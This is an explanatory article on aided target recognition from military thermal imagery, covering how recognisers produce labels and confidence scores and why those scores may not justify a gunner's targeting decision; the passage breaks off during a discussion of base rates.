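# Aided target recognition from thermal imagery and the use of confidence scores in human targeting decisions

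## What aided target recognition does and why it uses thermal images

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that searches the picture from a military sensor, marks objects that may be targets and labels them for a person, who decides what to do. The sensor is often a thermal camera, which forms its picture from the heat that objects give off. For example, a gunner in an armoured vehicle at night sees a grey picture of a field and a tree line. The software has drawn a box around a bright patch near the trees and labelled it "tank", with the number 0.8. The gunner must fire, hold fire or keep looking, often within seconds. The number is the software's confidence score, which people often read as the chance that the label is right. Whether the score helps the gunner decide correctly depends partly on what a thermal picture can show and on how broad the category "tank" is.

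### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit, whereas an ordinary camera records light they reflect from the sun or a lamp. Everything on the ground emits some infrared radiation, and hotter things emit more. Military thermal cameras work in two bands, the mid-wave infrared (wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometres) and the long-wave infrared (8 to 12 micrometres). Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) explain in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* that the atmosphere lets radiation through well in these bands.

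The camera turns differences in radiation into differences in brightness. *Forward Looking Infrared*, an appendix to a draft US Army manual for the Javelin anti-tank missile, describes how a tank looks with its engine running. The engine compartment appears brightest, the hull darkest and the suspension in between. A gunner using the Javelin's sight can tell a target from its background only if their temperatures differ by at least 1°F (about 0.6°C).

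The camera works as well in darkness as in daylight because the objects themselves emit the radiation it detects. Haze, dust and some smoke also weaken infrared less than they weaken visible light. But heavy rain, snow, thick fog and smoke with large particles reduce the radiation that reaches the camera, so the picture has less contrast and the gunner can't see as far. Even so, Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, ranked thermal imagers as the US Army's most common battlefield sensors after the human eye and night-vision goggles.

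A thermal image also depends on what the vehicle has been doing. A tank that has just driven stands out because its engine and road wheels are hot, but after some hours at rest it may be barely warmer than the grass. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show that when an operator turns up the camera's gain, or amplification, to find such a tank, the detector's random noise becomes visible along with the tank, and hides it if it is faint enough.

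The sun also changes how a vehicle looks in a thermal image. According to *Forward Looking Infrared*, dark woodland paint heats faster than pale desert paint, and thick armour warms and cools slowly. At noon the vehicles, roads and buildings in a landscape are the hottest things in view and the river is the coldest. By midnight the order has reversed, and a parked vehicle is among the coldest objects, apart from any heat left in its engine and exhaust. Around dawn and dusk the temperatures cross, and for a while everything in the scene is nearly equally warm, so a vehicle can disappear into its background. Rain and snow also reduce the contrast, because they keep the sun from heating anything much. Ratches adds that firing, movement, wetness and camouflage alter a vehicle's appearance too. These changes matter to the software as much as to the gunner, because a recogniser compares a new image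 with stored or learned examples, and one vehicle can produce many different images.

### Detection, recognition and identification

Engineers who design military sights distinguish between detecting, recognizing and identifying a target. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) defines detection as telling an object of possible military interest from the background. Recognition means naming the object's class, such as truck, personnel carrier or tank, as the word on the gunner's display does. Identification means naming the member of the class, such as an American M60 or a Russian T-72.

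Each level needs more detail than the one before. In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's night vision laboratory, published an experiment that measured how much. His observers looked through image intensifiers, devices that amplify faint light, at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of parallel bars. Johnson expressed the difficulty of each task as the number of line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) that an observer must resolve across the vehicle's smallest dimension, usually its height. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming*, give the results as one line pair for detection, four for recognition and eight for identification. At those values an observer succeeds about half the time.

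The link with distance is simple arithmetic. If a sight can resolve *f* line pairs per milliradian (the angle that one metre fills at a distance of one kilometre), then a target *H* metres high at a range of *R* kilometres spans

*N* = *f* × *H* / *R*

line pairs. Take a tank 2.4 metres high and a sight that resolves five line pairs per milliradian. At 1.5 kilometres the tank spans eight line pairs, enough for identification by Johnson's criteria. At 3 kilometres it spans four, enough for recognition. At 12 kilometres one is left, and the observer can tell only that something is there. Real ranges are shorter, because the air weakens the contrast as the distance grows. Magnification does not bring the detail back: it enlarges a picture that the optics have already blurred.

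Half the observers still fail at each of these ranges. The Army derived its curves relating success to resolution from later field trials in which, as Ratches and colleagues note, observers were told to respond only when they were very confident. This kept false reports rare, but a crew under fire may not wait until it is that confident.

Johnson's method also has a technical weakness, because it rates a sight by the finest detail the sight can show and ignores how well it shows coarser detail. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that this gives wrong predictions for many modern digital cameras. Their replacement calculates how far the target's contrast exceeds the lowest contrast the observer can see through the sight at each size of detail, then adds up the results.

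Neither method can predict the range at which a crew will identify a T-72, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs consider that question incomplete, because how hard a vehicle is to identify depends on which other vehicles it might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, a US ally, owned both Russian T-62s and American M60s. Russian tanks look much alike, so telling an Iraqi tank from an Egyptian one would be harder, and possible only at shorter range, if the Egyptians brought their T-62s. When experimenters removed three lookalikes from a set of twelve vehicles, observers identified the remaining nine more often at the same distances.

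The same dependence applies to software. A recogniser compares a new image with the examples in its target library and chooses its label from the vehicles there. A label that is easy to get right in one theatre of war may be hard in another.

### Who makes the decision

The processing behind AiTR can also run without a person. Ratches distinguishes aided from automatic recognition by who makes the final decision. In aided recognition, the software marks an image, and a human observer judges whether the marks are correct and what to do about them. In automatic target recognition (ATR), the machine completes the task alone, as in a missile that finds and selects its own target after launch. Such a system may have no display. The terms overlap because people in the field also use "ATR" for the whole subject. According to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, most ATR systems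 in this broader sense are aided systems.

Armies want aided target recognition mainly because searching is slow. An observer scans with a wide field of view, sees something suspicious, switches to a narrow field of view, usually finds nothing, and goes back. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs report that in search experiments with many targets and a good camera, observers typically switched three times before they found a target. With fewer targets or a poorer camera, they switched many times. For a ground vehicle, the area to search may extend all the way around it, and whichever side finds the other first has the advantage. The number of sensors has also grown faster than the number of people who watch them. Software on a drone can send back only the parts of the scene that seem to hold targets, which saves both radio bandwidth and the operator's attention.

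Ratches cites measurements in which people with an aid found targets in roughly a tenth of the time that people alone needed. In the same review, he judged that humans still discerned targets considerably better than the algorithms of 2011 did. The argument for the aid was speed, since the software would search the scene and a person would judge what it marked. This works only if the marks are worth checking, and Ratches found useful performance mainly in scenes with little to cause errors.

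### How the software goes wrong

A recogniser can fail to mark a target (a miss) or mark something that is not a target (a false alarm). Engineers can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, software that marked every point in the image would miss no targets, but it would be useless because it would not distinguish targets from anything else.

Most false alarms come from clutter, the features of the background that resemble targets. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists a hot patch of ground and an opening between two trees as examples. A confuser is a specific object that looks like a target, and testers sometimes place confusers in a scene. Clutter also makes targets harder for people to find. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two thermal images of the same hot target in the same place, with the same contrast against its surroundings. The target is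 obvious in one image but hard to find in the other, where nearby objects are also hot. They estimate that clutter can change the range at which people acquire a target by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the camera's design.

Nobody has found a good way to measure clutter. After attempts to quantify it had failed, Ratches and colleagues relied on trained observers to rate scenes as low, medium or high in clutter. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that the problem is circular, because a program that could measure how much of a scene merely resembles targets would have to tell targets from clutter, and would then itself be a recogniser. A scene that is hard for one algorithm may be easy for another. These problems make it difficult to know beforehand how far to trust a given recogniser in new terrain.

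Each false alarm uses up some of the time the aid was meant to save the gunner. Ratches writes that the operator will switch the aid off if there are too many. Firing at a false target, such as a hot rock, is worse because it shows the enemy where the shooter is.

### Why people need training to check the label

The gunner guards against such errors by looking at the image and judging it independently. However, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs observe that images become less natural to read as the wavelength moves away from visible light, and that untrained observers find thermal images very difficult. Familiar cues such as colour, markings and shadows are missing or altered, and the observer instead sees patches of heat whose position depends on how the vehicle is built.

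Soldiers can learn these patterns. *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training* (O'Kane and O'Connor, 1998) reports that a multimedia program tested on 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, effectively taught the shapes and locations of the heat sources, mainly engines. Engine location helps soldiers tell vehicles apart. A thermal picture in The War Zone's *Army Tanks And Other Vehicles Get New Paint Jobs To Help Hide* shows heat spreading from the front of a Soviet-era 2S3 self-propelled howitzer, where its engine is, whereas a T-72 has its engine at the rear. But the cue is strong only when the engine has been running, and it looks different from each side. Soldiers have to learn every vehicle from many angles and in several thermal states, along with the friendly vehicles that resemble it, so training takes a long time. Without it, a soldier can do little more than accept or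 reject the software's identification.

### Type, allegiance and lawful target

Even a correct label, such as "tank", may give only the type of object and not the specific model. In the kind of recognition test that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe, calling a T-72 a Sheridan, an American light tank, would count as correct because both are tanks.

Identifying a vehicle may not show which side it belongs to. When two armies use different vehicles, an observer who identifies the vehicle has usually identified the side. Sanders and Currin studied such a case using simulated infrared images of NATO and Warsaw Pact armoured vehicles. They measured separately the resolution that trained observers needed to tell friend from foe and the resolution they needed to identify the vehicle. If both sides use the same model, a sharper image of its shape does not help. *Definitions and Performance Measures*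 lists "enemy T-72 versus NATO T-72" among the cases that do not fit neatly into a scheme of vehicle types. The crew has to tell the two apart by other means, such as a radio reply, a marking or the reported positions of friendly units.

Recognising a vehicle's type does not settle whether anyone may attack it, which the law of armed conflict governs. The crew of an enemy tank may have surrendered, and a truck may be the civilian version of a military model. The same textbook chapter leaves the organisers of each test to decide whether marking such a truck is a success or a false alarm. People on foot are harder to judge because what matters is often what they intend to do, and Ratches counted identifying intent among the hardest tasks that armies wanted from the technology. A US Army training circular quoted by Soldier Systems Daily refers to using direct fire, meaning fire at a target the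 shooter can see, on a "confirmed threat", which requires knowing more than the type of vehicle.

The 0.8 on the gunner's display applies only to the label "tank" and does not indicate whether the tank is hostile. If the bright patch by the trees is an Egyptian T-62 fighting on the gunner's side, the label is correct and the score may be justified, but firing would kill allies.

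## How a recogniser turns a thermal image into a label and a score

A recogniser cleans up the thermal image, finds bright patches that could be vehicles, rules out those that are just warm ground, and compares the rest with known vehicles. It then shows the gunner a label and a score, such as "tank" and 0.8. Older recognisers do this in separate stages, while newer ones use one neural network for most of these steps. Recognisers also calculate the score in different ways, so 0.8 from one need not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

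### From the camera to the display

A raw thermal image shows flaws from the camera as well as heat from the scene. Dead detector elements leave fixed dots, and electronic noise adds speckle. Software fills in the dots from neighbouring pixels and smooths the speckle, but careless smoothing also blurs the target. In early research for the US Army's night vision laboratory, Milgram and Rosenfeld's *Object Detection in Infrared Images* compared two smoothing methods. One replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it, and the other uses their median, or middle value. If eight pixels in a block of nine read 10 and a faulty one reads 90, the average is about 19 but the median is 10. Averaging blurred a tank's outline into the background and made small, faint targets less distinct. The median kept the outline sharp, although it rounded the corners.

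Next, a detector searches the corrected image for regions that may hold targets. *Automatic Target Acquisition of the DEMO III Program* (Der, Chan and colleagues, 2002) describes one that the US Army Research Laboratory built for an unmanned scout vehicle. It places a rectangle the size of a large vehicle, 7 metres by 3, at every pixel and measures seven features. The most important is the brightest point in the rectangle, because a vehicle's engine or exhaust is often much hotter than anything nearby. The next is the difference in average brightness between the rectangle and its surroundings. The other five measure sharp detail, uneven temperature and straight edges, which are more common in manufactured objects than in natural ones.

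The detector expresses each feature as a number of standard deviations above the average for that image, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The same vehicle therefore scores lower in a scene full of hot spots. The formula 1 − *e*^(−*aG*) then converts the sum, *G*, to a score between 0 and 1. The designer chooses the constant *a*, and this choice changes the score for the same image. If *G* is 3.2, the score is 0.80 when *a* is 0.5 and 0.96 when *a* is 1. Der and colleagues state that their score is not an estimate of probability, and that they used the range from 0 to 1 because evaluators find it convenient.

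The detector picks candidates by taking the highest-scoring pixel, blanking out a vehicle-sized area around it, and repeating this with the remaining pixels until it has a fixed number of candidates. An empty field therefore yields as many candidates as a field full of tanks. In one of the laboratory's images, the top candidate was a real target and the second was a warm spot on a dirt road.

A clutter rejecter then examines the candidates. It processes only a few small regions, so it can use more computation on each. The laboratory's version first shortens the description of each region by principal component analysis, which finds the patterns in which the training images differ most and describes a new image by how much of each pattern it contains. This can reduce 800 numbers to about 50 with little distortion. A small neural network turns the shorter description into a value near +1 for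 a target or −1 for clutter. This value alone gave worse results than the detector's score. Der and colleagues explain that the network separated targets from clutter well but estimated its confidence poorly. The chain improved on the detector only when a second network combined the value with the detector's features.

The classifier takes the remaining regions, extracts features that distinguish one vehicle from another, such as the outline or the position of hot areas, and chooses a label. The recogniser then sends a report. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the report gives at least the target's position in the image and on the map, its labels and a probability estimate for each label. Sometimes the operator receives only the top label and its probability estimate. The operator may also see a poorer image than the software did. In the textbook's example, the software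 receives 120 frames a second with 14 bits per pixel (16,384 levels of brightness), while the person watches 30 frames a second with 8 bits (256 levels). A gunner may therefore be unable to see what the label is based on because the display doesn't show it.

### Template matching

The classifier in many older systems compares the region with a library of stored pictures, or templates. Ratches writes that the library for a tank's gun sight has to cover every threat vehicle and its variants from all angles and in a range of thermal states. Covering ten vehicles at 5-degree intervals around the compass, in four thermal states, takes 2,880 templates, even if every turret points forward.

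Engineers can make templates from real thermal images or from computer models. Der and Chellappa (1993), in *Probe Based Recognition of Targets in Infrared Images*, used computer-aided design (CAD) models of four vehicles and drew each one's outline at intervals of 5 degrees. Their program counted the points along the outline where the brightness changed sharply. They left temperature out of the templates because they could not predict it. In their calculations, a steel slab lying on soil was 13°C warmer in the sun than in the shade, and for most materials shade mattered more than what the slab was made of. A real vehicle's own heat adds to the uncertainty. Kramer, Perschbacher and colleagues (1993), in *Relational template-matching algorithm for FLIR automatic target recognition*, report another Army-sponsored method, designed to tolerate large changes in a vehicle's thermal appearance.

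Before comparing a region with a template, the software has to make them the same size. With the camera in Der and Chellappa's study, a vehicle 5 metres long and 3 metres high fills about 80 by 48 pixels at 1 kilometre but only 16 by 10 at 5 kilometres. Given the range, the software can rescale the region to the size it would have at a standard distance. Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao (2023), in *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, do this for a neural classifier, rescaling every vehicle as if it stood 2 kilometres away. Enlarging the image of a distant vehicle adds no detail. A laser rangefinder measures the range directly. Without one, the software often estimates the range by assuming that the ground is flat, which Ratches warns can produce large errors in the range and so in the expected size.

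The usual measure of similarity is normalised cross-correlation. The software subtracts the average brightness of the region from each of its pixels, and does the same for the template. If *F* stands for the resulting values in the region and *T* for those in the template, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*F* × *T*) / √(Σ*F*² × Σ*T*²)

where Σ means the sum over all pixels. The result lies between −1 and +1. Here are two templates and a region of an image, each reduced to nine pixels. Both vehicles face right. The tank has its engine at the back and the truck has its engine at the front.

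| | Tank template | Truck template | Region of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 40, 60, 40 |
| Middle row | 7, 5, 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 100, 90, 60 |
| Bottom row | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 3 | 60, 50, 40 |

The average pixel value is 3 in both templates and 60 in the region. After subtracting the average, the rows of the tank template are (−2, 0, −2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −2), and those of the region are (−20, 0, −20), (40, 30, 0) and (0, −10, −20). Multiplying each template pixel by the matching region pixel and adding the products gives 340. The squares add up to 32 for the template and 3,800 for the region, so *r* is 340 / √(32 × 3,800), or 0.98. The same calculation for the truck gives 0.40, so the software returns "tank".

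The region is more than ten times as bright as the template, but this does not affect *r*. Adding a constant to every pixel or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves *r* unchanged, so the camera's brightness and gain settings do not affect the match. A change in the pattern of heat does affect it. If the tank cooled until its bright and dark parts changed places, *r* would fall to −0.98, which is why the library needs several thermal states. If the tank faced left, it would match the truck template at 0.98. Adding a left-facing tank template would not help, because with only nine pixels it would be identical to the truck's. *Template Matching Advances and Applications in Image Analysis* (2016) lists rotation and changes of scale among the method's weaknesses.

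The software slides each template across the region and keeps the position where it matches best. Some designs merge many views into one template to save time. *Zero-Aliasing Correlation Filters for Object Recognition* (2014) describes an experiment on thermal video in which eight templates, one per vehicle, covered every direction the vehicles could face.

Vehicles in the field also differ from their models. Wells and Beckner (1999), in *Automatic Rapid Updating of ATR Target Knowledge Bases*, studied missile guidance that compares thermal images with pictures predicted from CAD models. Their program for aligning a model with an image worked part of the time, but it often failed when a vehicle had extra fuel barrels or its gun was in a different position. They proposed correcting the models from reconnaissance images before an attack, which would require a recent picture of the particular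 vehicle.

### From stored pictures to learned weights

A library can store patterns instead of complete pictures. The Army Research Laboratory's scout vehicle had to recognise an M113 armoured personnel carrier, a Humvee and two kinds of heated plywood target. Der and colleagues sorted the training images into ten groups, four views of each vehicle and one of each plywood target, and stored five principal patterns for each group. The software tries to rebuild a new image region from each group's five patterns and measures the error. It corrects for some groups being generally easier to rebuild, then takes the label from the group with the smallest error. A side view of an M113, for example, should be easiest to rebuild from the patterns for that view.

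A neural network keeps no separate entry for each vehicle. The usual type for images, a convolutional network, passes the image through layers of small filters. Each filter is a grid of numbers, called weights. The network slides the filter over its input, multiplying and adding much as in correlation. Early layers respond to edges and spots, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a hot patch above a row of wheels. The last layer produces one number for each class of vehicle.

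To set these weights, engineers show the network labelled images and measure its error, and a training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Sami and colleagues use a common measure called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the correct class. A score of 0.8 for the correct class gives an error of 0.22, and a score of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. Training therefore pushes the correct class's score towards 1.

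A template-matching recogniser compares an image with a bank of reference pictures, and an engineer can look up the stored view that matched best. People often describe all recognisers this way, but the description is only loosely true of a neural network, which uses its training images to set millions of weights and then runs without them. Engineers can add a vehicle to a template library by adding templates, but to add one to a network they normally have to retrain it, which may also change its output for the old vehicles.

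### Where the number comes from

The numbers from a network's last layer can be negative or larger than 1. Many classifiers convert them into scores with the softmax formula. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the raw values for the classes, the score for class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = *e*^*z*ᵢ / (*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … )

Suppose the raw values for the gunner's bright patch are 3.0 for a tank, 1.2 for a truck and 0.5 for a personnel carrier. Raising *e* to these powers gives 20.1, 3.3 and 1.6, which add up to about 25.1. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.80 for the tank, 0.13 for the truck and 0.07 for the personnel carrier. The scores always add up to 1, so they look like probabilities even if they don't match how often the label is right.

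Each score also depends on which other classes are available. If engineers added a tractor class and its raw value were also 3.0, the tank's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.44, although the evidence for a tank would be the same.

Many current detectors find and classify objects in one pass. The best-known family is YOLO, named after the 2015 paper *You Only Look Once*. The original version divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, the network predicts several boxes, a confidence value for each box, and the probability of each class if the cell contains an object. The box's confidence, often called objectness, combines the chance that the box contains an object with how well the box fits it. YOLO measures the fit by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover.

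The final score is the box's confidence multiplied by the class probability. A box with a confidence of 0.90 and a tank probability of 0.89 scores 0.80, and so does a box with a confidence of 0.80 and a tank probability of 1.00. In the first case there is some doubt about the type of vehicle, and in the second the only doubt is whether the box contains an object and fits it well. The gunner can't tell from the score which case applies.

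The detector then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Several boxes may remain around one vehicle, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and removes others that overlap it heavily. *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024) describes the same process for images that combine visible light with long-wave infrared.

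Later YOLO versions, including the widely used YOLOv5, convert each class's raw value *z* separately with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) instead of applying softmax across the classes. The class scores therefore need not add up to 1 and can all be low at once.

### Objects missing from the library

Suppose the bright patch is a farm tractor and the library holds only the tank and truck templates. The nine pixel values are 50, 50, 50 in the top row; 80, 80, 50 in the middle row; and 50, 80, 50 in the bottom row. The correlation is 0.75 with the tank template and 0.25 with the truck template, so if the software must choose one of them, it reports a tank.

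A softmax classifier's scores depend only on the differences between the raw values, so subtracting 3 from each raw value leaves the scores unchanged. If the tractor's raw values were 0 for a tank, −1.8 for a truck and −2.5 for a personnel carrier, the tank would still score 0.80. All three raw values are much lower than before, which may mean that the object resembles none of the classes, but the scores do not reflect this drop.

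Forced choices like this are common. Der and colleagues' recogniser always picks the group with the smallest error, even if every error is large. *SqueezeDet* (2016) describes a one-pass detector for self-driving cars that labels each box with the most likely of the classes it was trained on. Its score also includes objectness, which should be low for empty background. But a tractor is an object, and it may look enough like a vehicle in one of those classes to score highly.

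A reject option lets the recogniser return no label, most simply when the best score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the template matcher would reject the tractor at 0.75, but it would also reject a half-hidden tank that scored 0.7. Der and Chellappa's program used such a threshold and reported "no target" if the best outline did not fit well enough. Their tests do not show how well this worked for unfamiliar vehicles, because they ignored detections of any vehicle for which they had no CAD model.

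Designers can also include the label "other". *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes labels arranged in a tree, in which a T-72 is a kind of tank, which is a kind of military vehicle. "Other" can appear at any level, for example to mean a tank of a type that the designers did not list. A recogniser may also stop at "tank" if it cannot identify the model. A template matcher, however, may compare the image only with specific models and report "tank" because the T-72 matched best. If separate networks label the vehicle's type and model, their labels may conflict, with one network outputting "truck" and the other "T-72".

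A neural network learns the class "other" from examples, as it does its target classes, and nobody can collect examples of everything that might appear on a battlefield. The "other" label is therefore most dependable for objects like those the designers included in the training examples.

### A recent design for small targets

YOLO detectors were first developed for colour photographs, in which objects are often large, but a distant vehicle in a thermal image may be only a few pixels high. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) adapts the small version of YOLOv5 to such targets, using Army thermal video of vehicles 1 to 5 kilometres away.

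Safdar and colleagues' main change was to add a finer grid on which the network predicts boxes. A network shrinks the image from layer to layer, which helps it combine information from a wide area but loses small objects. Standard YOLOv5 predicts boxes on three grids, the finest with one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels. YOLOatr adds a fourth, with one cell for every 4 by 4 pixels. A vehicle 16 pixels long and 10 high covers about two cells by one on the finest standard grid, and about four by two or three on the new one. The researchers also replaced the part of the network that merges fine and coarse layers. The new part learns how much weight to give each layer.

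Safdar and colleagues also changed the training. Engineers commonly alter training images at random to give the network more varied examples. The team turned off shearing, which slants the picture, because distant targets have too little structure to lose any. They rarely used mosaics, which combine several shrunken images, because shrinking such targets further would do more harm than good. They still often blended images and pasted objects from one into another to add variety. The network also performed slightly better starting from random weights than from weights learned on colour photographs, probably because the visual features of the photographs do not fit thermal images.

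These changes add less than 1% to the number of weights. They increased the time to process an image from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds, measured on a data-centre graphics processor rather than a vehicle's computer. YOLOatr still recognises only the vehicles in its training set, of which there were four in the main experiments. It also processes each video frame separately, so it cannot use movement to tell a vehicle from a warm rock.

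### Filling the library with synthetic images

Collecting real images is often the largest cost in developing a recogniser. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the expense of hiring test ranges, drivers and foreign military vehicles, and of flying the aircraft that carry the sensors. Some combinations of vehicle, weather and angle will always be missing, so engineers fill the gaps with artificial thermal images.

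One method starts from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle with a temperature at each corner of its surfaces. Software estimates the temperatures in between and draws the vehicle from any direction. Wells and Beckner used this method in their missile study, but only one of the seven models the Army gave them included temperatures. Other programs calculate the temperatures from physics. According to ThermoAnalytics' *Training Automated Target Recognition Systems with Physics-Based Signature Data*, the company's MuSES program predicts how vehicles look in the infrared, and a companion program automatically produces millions of labelled images. The company argues that measured images alone cannot train a recogniser successfully, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the alternative.

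Der and Chellappa's view that a vehicle's temperature is too hard to predict concerns what software could determine about one particular vehicle at the moment of recognition. For training, engineers can instead calculate many possible states, with the engine on or off and the sun on either side, and include them all. The library will still lack any state they did not think of.

Neural networks can also generate images from examples. In *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-Wave Infrared Images Using Deep Learning*, Arif and Mahalanobis (2020) used pairs of real thermal images, each showing the same vehicle from different angles, to train a network to produce other views from a single one. They then trained a classifier to recognise eight vehicles, using only generated images for one of them, the BRDM-2 armoured car. The classifier recognised most real images of the BRDM-2, but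 its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 79% when all the training images were real.

Sami and colleagues wanted to build a classifier for visible-light images using only labelled thermal images, so they used a network that translates between the two types. Because the network works in both directions, it could also turn photographs into artificial thermal images. But a photograph does not show whether an engine has been running, so the network has to estimate the heat from patterns in its training data.

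Backgrounds are harder to simulate than vehicles. Ratches describes tests in which a recogniser detected targets about equally often in real and simulated images, but its false alarm rate was very different. This was probably because the simulated landscapes contained different target-like features from real ones, and the artificial noise may not have matched a real camera's. Synthetic images are therefore more reliable for supplying a missing view of a T-72 than for teaching a recogniser to ignore hot rocks and gaps between trees.

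## What a confidence score means and when it justifies a decision

*Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a recogniser that labels an object "tank" with a score of 0.8. That score is the probability that the object is a tank only if certain conditions hold. The scores for all possible labels at one level of detail must add up to 1, and the training images and the images the recogniser later processes must be random samples from the same population. Designers often also assume that every class is equally common, so that a tank, a truck and a personnel carrier each have a probability of one third before anyone looks at the image. A battlefield is never a random sample of the places where engineers collected the training images, so in war these conditions hold only approximately.

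The textbook adds that people in the field use "confidence" colloquially for such a score, whereas statisticians use it for how precisely they have estimated a number. In the book's example, there may be an 80% probability that a T-72's true score lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The gunner's display shows no such range, so a 0.8 based on thousands of similar images looks the same as a 0.8 based on a few.

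### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(label is right | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Of 100 labels with a score of 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. To check this, engineers run the recogniser on images whose contents they know, sort the labels into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of labels that were right. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. A calibrated recogniser's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. Here is an invented test with 500 labels:

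| Scores in the bin | Labels | Average score | Labels that were right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.90 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of labels in each. Here it is (200 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.05 + 100 × 0) / 500, or 0.10. This average understates the gap in the worst bin, which is also the bin a gunner is most likely to act on. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.20 in this test.

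Both measures depend on where the engineers set the bin boundaries. Suppose half the labels in a bin have a score of 0.62 and half have a score of 0.78, and 72% of the first group and 68% of the second are right. The average score is 0.70 and 70% of the labels are right, so the gap is zero, even though every score is off by 0.10.

A recogniser's scores can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the gunner tell a good label from a bad one. If 70% of its labels are right and it gives every label a score of 0.7, its calibration error is zero, but the score is the same for right and wrong labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on other measures for this reason. One is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The constant 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21.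 A second recogniser might score half its labels 0.95 and the other half 0.45, and be right 95% of the time in the first half and 45% in the second. It also has 70% of its labels right and no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.15.

Calibration describes a whole collection of labels, so it may not hold for the conditions the gunner is in. For example, labels with a score of 0.8 might be right 95% of the time at noon and 65% of the time at dawn, when vehicles and ground are almost equally warm. In a test with as many images from noon as from dawn, the score would look perfectly calibrated, even though it is too low at noon and too high at dawn. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) argues for reporting results separately for each condition because the overall figure hides such differences.

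### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the error measure further only by pushing the scores closer to 1, so the scores keep rising after the labels have mostly stopped improving.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. Before the softmax step, the software divides every raw value by one number, the temperature *T*. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images kept out of training. The raw values from the gunner's bright patch were 3.0 for a tank, 1.2 for a truck and 0.5 for a personnel carrier. With a temperature of 2, they become 1.5, 0.6 and 0.25. The tank's score then falls from 0.80 to 0.59, while the truck's rises from 0.13 to 0.24 and the personnel carrier's from 0.07 to 0.17.

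Temperature scaling works well on familiar images. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the expected calibration error of one network, which sorted photographs into 100 classes, from 0.165 to 0.013. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several standard methods on radar images from a well-known target recognition collection. Temperature scaling did best, while two more flexible methods helped little or made the scores worse.

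But temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong label, because the class with the highest raw value stays the highest after the division. With only two classes, it also keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so a hot rock that scored higher than a real tank before scaling still does afterwards.

The method also assumes that later images resemble those the engineers used to choose *T*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this with classifiers of satellite images. The researchers fitted the temperature on clear images, then added fairly heavy artificial cloud. With the cloud added, one model's calibration error was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe changes, calibration methods of this kind can make the scores worse. A recogniser may need a temperature of 1.2 in clear air and 3 in smoke, so one fixed temperature would not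 suit both conditions.

### Base rates

Even if the vehicles look exactly as they did in training, a score can mislead when targets are rarer than they were in training. Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks, and marks as tanks 9 of the 10 tanks (90%) and about 50 of the other objects (5%). Only about 15% of its marks are correct, although it has judged 95% of all the objects correctly. If 500 of the objects had been tanks, the same software would have marked 450 tanks and 25 other objects, and about 95% of its marks would have been correct.

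The base rate affects the score in the same way. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a rule for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. In terms of odds it is

new odds = old odds × (odds of the class now / odds of the class in training).

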